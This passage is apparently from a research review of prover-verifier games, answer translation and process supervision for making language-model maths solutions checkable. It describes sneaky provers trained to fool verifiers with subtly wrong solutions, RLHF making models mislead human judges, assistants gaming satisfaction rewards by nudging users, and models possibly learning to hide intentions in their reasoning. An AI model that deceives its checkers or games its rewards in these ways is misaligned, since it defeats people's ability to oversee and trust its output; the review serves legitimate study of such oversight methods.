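where $a$ is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role.

The table uses a batch of four solutions that are right, wrong, right and wrong, with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The scores average zero, so centring doesn't change them. The table shows what each solution would earn under this reward, under a plain correctness grader, and under two alternatives that Kirchner and colleagues also tried.

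| Solution | Score | Correctness only | Signed relative, helpful | Signed relative, sneaky | Correctness-gated, helpful | Verifier score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Right | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

A correctness grader gives the third solution the same reward as the first, but in the helpful role the signed relative reward penalises it as much as the two wrong ones. It can even penalise a right solution more than a wrong one. A wrong solution with a centred score of 0.1 loses only 0.1, while a right solution just below the average loses 1. This breaks the theorem's condition that any solution suited to its role must receive a higher reward than any that isn't. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately broke this condition to put convincingness ahead of correctness, because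 training then went better.

The signed relative reward also provides a training signal when the solver has already mastered a problem. If all four solutions were right, the correctness grader would give each a reward of 1, favoring none of them. The signed relative reward would assign them 2, 1, −1 and −1.

The correctness-gated reward gives a solution the verifier's score if it suits the prover's role and −2 otherwise. A correct but unconvincing solution now gets a higher reward than any incorrect one, convincing or not, as the theorem requires. However, training went worse with this reward. The sneaky prover should need longer to fool the verifier in each successive round, but the time it needed fell from round 1 to round 3.

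Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the two roles had drifted into different styles. Most helpful solutions are right and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier can do well in training by recognising the style, without learning anything about mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. Under the correctness-gated reward, it could easily tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the signed relative reward, it could tell them apart by the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last. This is probably because the signed relative reward penalises any solution with a below-average score, which pushes both roles toward whatever style the verifier currently scores highest.

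The last alternative drops the roles and rewards the prover only for the verifier's score. The prover trains until its accuracy falls below 20%, and a balanced mix of its correct and incorrect solutions are added to the verifier's next training set. Verifiers generally became harder to fool this way, but human judges found the solutions no easier to assess in later rounds. Rewarding persuasion without regard to truth can also make people worse at judging a model's output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgments before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in two question-answering setups and for 90% in programming. The question-answering evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions, so they hadn't simply stopped trying.

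### Accuracy and legibility after five rounds

The solver trained only for correctness was the most accurate until about 8,000 steps. By then its solutions had grown to the maximum length, and its accuracy dropped sharply. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when assessing the solver's highly optimised solutions as when assessing less optimised ones.

Kim and Lee put accuracy at about 60% after the game, against 80% after correctness training. Since the game gave half the improvement that correctness training did, the starting model must have been near 40%. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The game therefore raised accuracy by some 20 points over the starting model without reducing legibility. Its final solutions were more legible than those from correctness training or from its own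 early rounds, but no more legible than the starting model's.

The verifier improved too. Kirchner and colleagues tested it by training new sneaky provers that shared no weights with a helpful one. After round 0, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. In another test, the verifier picked the best solution from a set in which half were correct, and it chose a correct one more often in later rounds. These tests cover only a few kinds of attack, so they show that the verifier became harder to deceive but don't establish soundness.

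Meanwhile, the wrong solutions became subtler. An early one, to a problem about a boy selling lemonade for charity, includes speculation that his relatives may have pressured him into it. A solution from round 3 is to a problem about two flatmates who need to paint 1,150 square feet, where a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. It adds up the rooms, then divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons, which cost $200, or $100 each, when the right answer is three gallons and $75 each. Every step but the division is sound, and a reader without a calculator could easily miss the error.

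### Seventy-five judges with 45 seconds each

For the main human study, Kirchner and colleagues sampled solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only solver after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each problem, they used at most one right and one wrong solution from each solver, and assigned the solutions at random to 75 contractors. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They got no feedback on their judgments and worked on the task for no more than four hours, which limited learning and fatigue. The study collected 15,983 judgments.

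Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They also excluded problems for which a solver's 128 samples were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. This second exclusion may have affected the comparison. If they applied it to each solver separately, the correctness-only solver would have lost more of the easy problems, because it got more of them right every time. Its remaining problems would then be harder, which alone would make its solutions harder to judge. However, human accuracy dropped most on problems that the solver could not reliably solve, so the effect of training probably wasn't uniform across problems.

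The scoring may also have penalized contractors for following their instructions, which were to judge the whole solution and not just its answer. If the study counted a judgment as right when it agreed with the answer key, as training did, then a contractor who rejected an unintelligible solution with the right final answer would have been marked wrong. Even so, a user with 45 seconds to judge that solution would have thrown away a right answer, which is one of the harms of illegibility.

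The balanced design also means that the study measures how well people can tell right solutions from wrong ones, not the error rate a user would experience. With a solver that is right 80% of the time, a user who accepted every solution would already be right 80% of the time.

An earlier pilot was less careful. Its ten contractors had a minute per solution and worked through the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy between rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this study potentially flawed, but it is the only source for three of their findings about people. The first is that sneaky solutions became harder to detect in later rounds, which they also state in their abstract without the warning. Fatigue could explain that decline in detection, though practice should have had the opposite effect. The second is that solutions trained on the verifier's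 score alone grew no more legible, and the third is the result for human judges when the verifier was as large as the prover.

### How weak the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's pretraining compute from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. Training progressed similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute.

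With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a prover that was neither accurate nor legible. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with repeated promises to define some useful concepts and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". A verifier this weak probably can't follow even a simple correct argument, so it can't reliably score one above nonsense.

When the prover and verifier had equal compute, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read, much like those of the correctness-only solver. The verifier also did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A simpler explanation for the poor legibility may be that a strong verifier can follow a tangled solution and so puts little pressure on the prover to write a clear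 one.

If so, the verifier's strength helps determine how much accuracy the solver loses and who benefits. A developer who wants solutions that people can check would need a verifier about as easy to confuse as those people. For grade-school mathematics and a 45-second limit, a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute seems to have been about right. But Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for that verifier size and reused it for the others, so they can't rule out that better settings would have made the smallest and largest verifiers work too.

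### Where the lost accuracy went

Sharing weights between the two roles may be one cause of the lost accuracy. The helpful prover's accuracy rises for most of a round and falls toward the end, when the same network has also become good at writing wrong answers. Kim and Lee saw the same late fall when they reproduced the game with small open models, so it isn't specific to GPT-4. If shared weights are the cause, a developer could easily recover some accuracy by keeping a copy of the prover from before the fall or by training two separate models. Training a helpful-only prover against the same verifiers would show whether weight-sharing is responsible. Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky-only provers but report no helpful-only run.

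A second explanation is that the prover had to reason and justify its answer in the same text. The correctness-only solver worked through questions in several ways, which probably raises accuracy, much as majority voting does. A prover that must also keep its solution easy to follow has less freedom to do this. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think their estimate of the tax may be too high. They propose letting one model solve the problem and another turn the result into a readable solution, which Kim and Lee later tried.

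Training settings could also matter. Apart from the mixture of solutions, Kirchner and colleagues mostly used the defaults from ChatGPT's training. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a training method can produce an apparent legibility tax. In that study, a stronger model and a frozen weaker one wrote solutions together, with a coin toss deciding which wrote each word. The stronger model learned from the joint solutions that ended in the right answer, so it had to write in a way the weaker one could continue.

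At the start, the stronger model put its calculations in a special bracket notation in 99% of its solutions. The weaker model didn't use this notation, and within 20 updates the stronger one had dropped it completely. The stronger model's accuracy on grade-school problems had meanwhile fallen from 39% to 33%, but losing the notation doesn't seem to explain the drop. When West and colleagues trained the stronger model by the same method without the weaker one, it kept the notation and its accuracy still fell, from 40% to 34%. They suspect that the method, which discarded failed attempts, had gradually shifted the training toward easy problems. Training on failed attempts as well, and giving the weaker model's words less weight, removed most of the accuracy loss, but the notation still disappeared.

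The OpenAI result can't be dismissed in quite the same way, because Kirchner and colleagues also trained a solver for correctness with the same algorithm, and its accuracy rose much further. But the two solvers' training differed in more than the reward. The prover restarted each round, so its final version had only one round of training steps, and it spent half of them in the sneaky role. Later rounds also ran longer, because the sneaky prover took longer to catch up, so some of the helpful prover's improvement from round to round may come from more training. Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between rounds stopped early and rounds of fixed length, which is some evidence against this.

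The reward itself has received too little scrutiny. It penalizes right answers that the verifier scores low, and sometimes gives a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. This would probably lower accuracy even with separate weights, a private scratchpad and perfect tuning. The correctness-gated reward doesn't have this flaw, but it also allowed the two roles to diverge in style, so comparing the two rewards can't isolate the flaw's effect on accuracy.

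Using a single easy dataset limits what one can conclude about the accuracy loss, though it doesn't explain the loss. Solutions to grade-school problems are short and fairly standard. On harder problems, the loss could be larger because a weak verifier may be unable to follow any correct solution. It could be smaller if having to justify each step prevents errors that a solver wouldn't make in simple arithmetic.

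### Harder problems since 2024

In Kim and Lee's reproduction, the closest thing to a replication, the game raised accuracy from 9.6% to 22.3%, while correctness training raised it to 57.0%. The game therefore achieved a little over a quarter of the gain from correctness training, compared with half at OpenAI. This confirms that the tax isn't unique to one company's models, but the problems were again grade-school mathematics, and no people judged the solutions.

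Later work on harder problems has borrowed parts of the design for other purposes. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter solver together with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge divides the solver's reasoning into slices and marks each as sound or not. The solver's reward is the share of slices marked sound, plus 1 if its answer is right. A right answer with six sound slices out of ten earns 1.6, and a wrong one with nine out of ten earns 0.9. Unlike the signed relative reward, this reward is never higher for a wrong answer than for a right one.

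The solver's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, and Liu and colleagues also report gains over standard reinforcement learning. So training against a judge can raise accuracy on hard problems. But the training had no sneaky role, and the main results measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether the solutions became easier to check. In a second experiment, with a judge as large as the solver, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 53.7%. Kirchner and colleagues also trained an accurate prover with a verifier of equal size, but its solutions were hard to read.

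*RL Tango* (2025) likewise trained a solver and a verifier together on mathematics, and the verifier's judgments improved steadily. *SPC* (2025) kept the sneaky role but gave it to a separate model, which avoids the problem of shared weights. That model turns a correct step into a wrong one, and a critic learns to catch the error. To check that the altered step is wrong, another model finishes the solution several times from each version. *SPC* uses the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. Because the goal is to train a better critic, the experiment has no helpful prover whose accuracy could suffer.

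*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) nearly reverses the 2024 design. It alternates between training a verifier and training a solver on competition-level proofs, but the solver starts each time as a copy of the verifier. The verifier is then as capable as the solver, which helps with difficult proofs but does not specifically reward the solver for writing proofs that a weaker reader could follow.

According to the related-work survey in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), prover–verifier games have served mainly as a training device. None of these later experiments combines a weak verifier, a sneaky role, a correctness-only baseline and human judges, so the main evidence on how much legibility reduces accuracy in such a game still comes from grade-school problems and 2024 models. Repeating the experiment today would require harder problems, because Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter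 model solved 90.6% of a standard grade-school test before they trained it. Correctness training could add less than 10 percentage points to that score.

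## Solving first and translating afterwards

In the ordinary game, the prover works out its answer and persuades the verifier in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting the work between two models. The first would reason in whatever way gets the most answers right, and the second would learn to turn that reasoning into a well-written proof. They hoped this would make solutions legible with little or no loss of accuracy. They also suggested the split for safety, because training a model's chain of thought to satisfy a verifier might teach the model to hide its intentions, whereas a separate translator leaves the original text unchanged. Kim and Lee built and tested such a system in 2026.

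### A fixed solver and two translators

Kim and Lee first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A translator reads the problem $x$ and the solver's solution $s$, and writes a new solution. Like the prover in the original game, it has two roles. The faithful translator $\tau$ should write a convincing solution that ends in the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The sneaky translator $\tau'$ should write a convincing solution that ends in a wrong answer. It also receives the correct answer $y$, so it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem.

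Let $f(s,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ has the same final answer as $s$, and 0 otherwise. With $v$, $c$ and $r$ as in the original game, the translator's reward is

$$R_T = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r\big(v(x,\tau(s)),\,f(s,\tau(s))\big) + r\big(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,1-c(x,\tau'(s,y))\big)\Big].$$

The only real change is that agreement with the solver replaces correctness in the first term. The verifier still learns to predict correctness. So if the solver gives the incorrect answer that Shawna's father is 75, the faithful translator has to write a solution that reaches 75, and the verifier should reject it. A translator that corrected the answer to 45 would lose reward, because $r$ is always higher for a solution that suits the translator's role than for one that doesn't.

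This is why Kim and Lee needed a definition of completeness that covers only correct answers. Under the original definition, a faithful translator could be checkable only if its solver were perfect. They also define soundness more broadly, so that the verifier must reject every wrong solution, whoever writes it.

Kim and Lee prove that the players are at an equilibrium of the verifier-first game exactly when the translator is faithful and completeness and soundness hold. Most of the proof follows the original one, but it also shows that a translator that had changed the solver's answer would gain by changing it back. In the new case, the solver is wrong. Both translators are then trying to trick the verifier, as Kim and Lee remark, and at equilibrium both fail.

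A faithful translator has exactly the solver's accuracy, so at equilibrium there is no legibility tax. But the theorem makes the same unrealistic assumptions as the original, so it doesn't show that a real translator can find an acceptable justification for each correct answer. For example, if a solver has used Fermat's test to recognise a 600-digit number as composite, rewriting its solution won't produce the factors, which a verifier that can only multiply would need.

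### The reward for defending a wrong answer

In practice, Kim and Lee used a different reward from the one in the theorem. The translator writes four solutions in one role, and Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores for them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A translation earns −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores below average. Otherwise, it earns its rescaled score if the solver was right, and minus that score if the solver was wrong.

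Suppose that all four translations keep the solver's answer and that the verifier scores them 3, 1, −1 and −3.

| Verifier's score | Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −1 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The theorem requires the reward for a faithful translation to rise with the verifier's score, even when the solver is wrong. In the last column, this reward rises from −2 to −0.45 and then falls to −1.34. Kim and Lee presumably reversed the sign to discourage persuasive defences of wrong answers, a sensible aim. However, a rescaled score can't exceed √3 (about 1.73) when there are four translations, so even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer earns more than an unconvincing one.

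The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three. In this example, the most convincing defence scores 0.14 above that average and the second most convincing scores 1.33 above it, so training makes both more likely. The translator does best by being slightly more persuasive than its own average. Giving unconvincing translations of wrong answers a reward of 0 instead of −2 would remove this incentive, though the translator could respond to the change only to the extent that it can tell when the solver has made a mistake.

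### 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators, and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They split 16,000 grade-school problems evenly between the verifier and the other models, and sampled 16 solutions from the solver for each problem. Training ran for eight rounds. The models restarted from their initial weights each round, as in OpenAI's training, but Kim and Lee gave each round's translations twice the weight of the previous round's in the verifier's training data.

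| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver, then the faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the drop from 57.0% to 56.9% amounts to one problem.

I don't think this result is much evidence about the legibility tax. The faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so a model that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would also have kept all of the solver's accuracy. We would need to know how many of the correct translations the verifier accepts and how many of the wrong ones it rejects, but Kim and Lee don't report either rate. They do report that the sneaky translator needed more training steps to become convincing in the second round than in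 the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

An untrained translator would have been a useful baseline. The base model, given the same prompt, might also preserve nearly all the answers, in which case the only argument for the game would be better legibility.

The 22.3% is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of room to reason first may be a main cause, and the ordinary prover also spent half of its training in the sneaky role. Giving the ordinary prover a private scratchpad would show how much of the 35-point gap comes from training one model to be both correct and checkable. The base model solves under a tenth of grade-school problems, which probably makes it lose more accuracy when it has little room to reason. A current model might lose much less.

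### A missing sum

No people judged the translations. Kim and Lee observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. Their example is a problem about a librarian in which readers borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total (168).

Before training, the faithful translator's solution has five wordy steps, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it has only two steps, which give yesterday's 42 books and calculate 3 × 42 = 126 for today. It then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To accept the first solution and reject the second, a verifier has to identify that the problem requires a total and do the addition itself.

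Kim and Lee present the shorter translation as an improvement because it gets straight to the point, and perhaps it is for a reader who can add 42 and 126. But the game was supposed to make the translator write down whatever a weaker reader needs, and here it seems to have made the translator leave some of that out. The verifier may have been too strong. Although it had about a fifth of the translator's parameters, it came from a newer family of models and could probably do this addition unaided. However, Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier a third of that size and saw little improvement in legibility.

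This example shows why a tidy appearance is a poor measure of legibility, though one example can't establish a pattern. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in.

The trained solver's own solution to this problem was already readable and included the sum. The example therefore doesn't test the case that motivated the proposal, in which training for correctness has produced a solution that people can't follow.

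### Correct answers that resist translation

A stricter translator makes the missing steps visible, but it also loses correct answers. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites a solver's answer as a series of small changes to a list of established facts. Each change needs one justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Language models judge whether the justification accounts for the whole change. The librarian translation would fail this test, because the answer goes from unknown to 168 without a computation. If a step fails and a limited number of repairs don't fix it, the system declines to answer.

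Saldivar and Slivinski tested the system on 185 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics. The solver, which could search the web, answered 155 correctly, but the system declined 58 of those answers. On a second set of 65 graduate-level science questions, it declined 26 of the solver's 59 correct answers. All seven questions in general physics passed, but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry did. They attribute the low rate in organic chemistry to the difficulty of formalising multi-step synthesis.

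Some of these declines have causes other than failed translation. The system should decline a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning, and some of the judges may have been too strict. Still, the losses are large, at 37% of the correct answers on one test and 44% on the other, and comparing the solver's accuracy before and after rewriting would not show them.

Whether the lost accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the 185 questions, the system gave 96 right answers and 9 wrong ones, while the unchecked solver gave 155 and 30. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, the system scores 96 − 9c and the solver 155 − 30c, so the system is better once c exceeds about 2.8. At that value of c, an answer is worth acting on only if it is at least 74% likely to be right.

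Saldivar and Slivinski also tested a method that takes less computation, in which a single model judges each answer as a whole and abstains when unsure. It passed 134 right answers and 14 wrong ones. The step-by-step system does better only when c exceeds 7.6, which corresponds to a required confidence of about 88%. This threshold is very uncertain because both systems passed so few wrong answers.

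The case for rewriting is stronger for proofs with planted errors. Out of 95 proofs with one planted error each, the step-by-step judges caught 90 and a judge of the whole proof caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, where the step-by-step judges caught 29 out of 32 and the whole-proof judge caught 20. This advantage is relevant because a translator rewarded for being convincing might well learn to hide premises. However, none of the planted errors came from a model trained to fool these judges.

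### Errors that enter in the rewriting

Translation can also spoil a sound argument. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics in which language-model agents accumulate small results. A separate verifier model checks each result before it is stored, and once the target theorem is proved, the system writes a paper for human readers.

In its largest project, on the combinatorial structures called matroids, the store grew to 3,157 results, 664 of which supported the theorem. A paper listing all 664 would be correct but unreadable. Condensing them introduced errors, typically where the system had combined several results into one. In another project, a key lemma in the first draft was wrong even though the stored results behind it were sound.

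Liu, Gao and colleagues say that the characteristic failure is a draft in which the theorems and overall route are right and only the written reasoning is wrong. Comparing final answers, as Kim and Lee do, would count such a draft as faithful. Danus instead sends the finished paper back to the verifier and revises it until it passes. This caught the faulty lemma, but the matroid paper still reached its human authors with one lemma that lacked a valid proof. That lemma was true and had a short proof elsewhere. Experts also typically took a week or two to check results that the system had produced in a day or two.

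### Compute and the original reasoning

Kim and Lee's solver and translator are the same size, so a translation as long as the original solution roughly doubles the compute used for writing. By Leike's measure, that is a tax of 100%, or 50% if the translation is half as long. A developer could avoid much of this extra compute by translating only the solutions that someone wants to check, since the answer doesn't depend on the translation. The eight rounds of training take additional compute during development.

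Because of that independence, the translated solution may not be "faithful", which in most research on chains of thought means reflecting how the model actually reached its answer. Kim and Lee's prompt asks the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but their reward checks only the answer. If the solver had seen the librarian problem before and remembered 168, the translator could supply a correct derivation that the solver never carried out.

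Translating afterwards is mostly harmless in mathematics, because a valid proof is valid however the solver found it, though readers may lose some guidance. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the awkward passages in a human proof show where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down, and that an over-polished proof makes the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. The loss is more serious when a reader wants to know why a system recommended a treatment or flagged a transaction, because a plausible justification written afterwards doesn't answer that question. Keeping the solver's scratch work alongside the translation would help if the scratch work is informative.

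*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) measures two properties of a model's reasoning. Causal importance is how much the model's answer changes when the reasoning is cut short. Sufficiency is whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it can also see the question. Training a small model for correctness lowered causal importance on 19 of 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. A translation produced by Kim and Lee's method could score well on sufficiency, but its causal importance should be close to zero because the translator already has the answer when it starts writing.

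Yu and colleagues then added both properties to the correctness reward. Training on the combined reward improved both properties and matched the accuracy of training for correctness alone. The method needs no translator, only a second model to measure sufficiency during training. However, reasoning can pass the sufficiency test with steps missing.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, had less success with a combined reward. They cut off a model's reasoning at three points and had three listeners (two other models and a copy of the model itself) continue from each point. The model earned a reward whenever a continuation reached the same answer as the model. On its own, this reward lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for one model and 2.2 for another. With an added reward for correctness, both models were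 less accurate on average than before training.

The weights may explain this. Each of the nine continuations earned one point if it reproduced the answer, and a correct answer earned only three. A wrong answer that all nine reproduced would therefore earn 9 points, one more than a right answer that five reproduced.

Training for the two goals separately within one model worked better. After the training on continuations, Sivakumaran and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights on the final answers alone. Averaged over four tests, the two models ended 1.8 and 1.5 points more accurate than they had started, but still 1.0 and 1.6 points less accurate than versions trained only for correctness.

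## Rewarding each step instead of the final answer

Process supervision scores each step of a solution, whereas most of the rewards described so far score the solution as a whole. A solver therefore can't get full credit for reaching the right answer through a mistake. This ought to make solutions easier to check, and some researchers have argued that it also makes them more accurate. The best evidence for improved accuracy comes from using step labels to choose among finished solutions, but attempts to train solvers on step rewards have had mixed results.

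### Collecting and using step labels

The usual way to collect step labels is to have a model write solutions and ask people to find the first mistake in each. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind for grade-school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that stated something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and everything after it counted as incorrect. The final dataset had 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

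For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels, mostly for much harder competition problems. Solutions with obvious errors would have wasted the annotators' time, so the researchers picked wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, each containing at least one mistake the model had failed to detect. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

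A process reward model learns to predict the label of each step, while an outcome reward model learns to predict only whether the final answer is right. To compare solutions, Lightman and colleagues estimate the chance that every step is correct by multiplying the probabilities that the process reward model gives to the steps.

In the problem about Shawna's father, the correct solution has three steps (Aliya is 3, Shawna is 9, the father is 45). The reward model might give these steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95 (all probabilities here are invented), which multiply to a score of 0.89. The wrong solution that makes Shawna 15 might get 0.99, 0.30 and 0.90. Its last multiplication is correct, but the misreading in the second step lowers the score to 0.27. The product also falls as solutions get longer. Three steps at 0.98 score 0.94 and twenty score 0.67, so a long solution scores lower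 than a short one even if each of its steps is just as reliable.

A developer can use these scores to pick a solution in best-of-N or to reward the solver during training. Only training can change how the solver writes, so only training can produce a legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' sense.

### Judging decisions in advance

In a post for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for process supervision on safety grounds. One of their examples is an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. A developer could train it on business returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever turns out well in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who is given AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. A system between the two would imitate human decisions but let an opaque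 predictor of long-term results choose among those that look equally good.

Their argument is partly practical and partly about safety. In long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, developers can't wait for enough outcomes to train on, so they have to judge the reasoning. A system trained on a measure of outcomes may also learn to game that measure, which becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

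Uesato and colleagues explain how judging individual actions removes one incentive to cheat. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could raise its reward by nudging them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't reinforce the nudging.

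That protection depends on rewarding each action only for how good it looks at the time. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Uesato and colleagues' training with step rewards met this condition because it treated each step as a separate episode. A method that adds up the step scores over a whole solution doesn't meet it, because an early step then gets credit for what it makes possible later. The difference hardly matters for school mathematics, where the solver has no users to manipulate, but it would matter for the business adviser.

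Process supervision also requires people who understand the task. A program can measure a computer chip's area and power consumption and reward a better layout, but judging each design decision takes an expert. The need for human approval is also a constraint, so process supervision will miss the best layout if it depends on a decision that no expert would approve.

### "There are 2 days in a day"

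In one problem from the DeepMind study, a man named Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The solver must find how many masks he uses every two days. One trained only on final answers correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. Checking answers against a key can't catch this sort of mistake, so Uesato and colleagues had people look for wrong steps in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems.

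Uesato and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter model. The most outcome-based solver saw five worked examples in its prompt, then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The most process-based solver learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers count this as process supervision because the training text contains every step, although the solver isn't rewarded for each one. Other solvers first learned to imitate the human solutions, then trained with reinforcement learning. At test time, each solver wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the system chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

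| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
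| Human solutions, then step rewards | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then outcome model's rewards | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The solvers in the first two rows have similar accuracy but differ much more in reasoning errors. The answer-only solver needed just a few tokens of human labelling per problem, while the other needed hundreds. The paper's main comparison is between reasoning-error rates of 12.4%, which it reports as the best for reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and 3.8% for its best process-based method.

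The paper's own results weaken this comparison. The fifth solver's reinforcement learning also rewarded only final answers, but just 3.7% of its right answers contained a wrong step. It differs from the 12.4% solver in having first imitated human solutions, which seems to have mattered more than whether the later rewards were for steps or answers. The error rates are also very imprecise. The 12.4% is an average over annotators. It would be 2.1% if both annotators had to agree on an error and 22.8% if one were enough. For the 3.8%, the range is 0.5% to 7.1%.

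The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at finding bad steps. It was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right, yet its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. By contrast, an assistant that manipulates its users may well get better ratings for it.

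The study shows no sign that training on step rewards imposes a legibility tax on the solver, and perhaps a small gain in accuracy. It allows a rough comparison between two solvers that began with the same training to imitate human solutions. When each wrote a single solution by always choosing the most likely next token, the one trained on final answers got 35.0% of problems wrong and the one trained on step rewards got 34.4% wrong. With majority voting, the error rates were 20.2% and 17.6%.

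The gain may not come from the step labels, though. To produce its training data, the step-reward method generated 96 candidates for every step and kept the best, while the answer-only method kept one random correct solution per problem. A solver trained with the outcome reward model, which needed no step labels of its own, got 31.2% wrong with single solutions and 17.8% with voting. It did better than the step-reward solver on one measure and about as well on the other.

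Sound steps also help a system withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Uesato and colleagues used the process reward model to choose answers from the solver that had imitated human solutions, then withheld the 30% with the lowest scores. The error rate among the remaining answers fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. For the solver trained only on final answers, the drop was threefold. They suggest that a reward model can score an answer more reliably when its steps are mostly correct, though they haven't tested this explanation.

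Withholding answers also reduces the number of right ones. Out of 100 problems, the full system gives 85.9 right answers and 14.1 wrong ones, while the cautious one gives 68.1 right and 1.9 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the cautious system scores higher once c exceeds about 1.46, which corresponds to requiring 59% confidence before answering.

### OpenAI's "negative alignment tax"

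Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 500 problems from MATH, the subset now known as MATH-500. A fixed solver generated 1,860 solutions to each problem. The solution the process reward model selected had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

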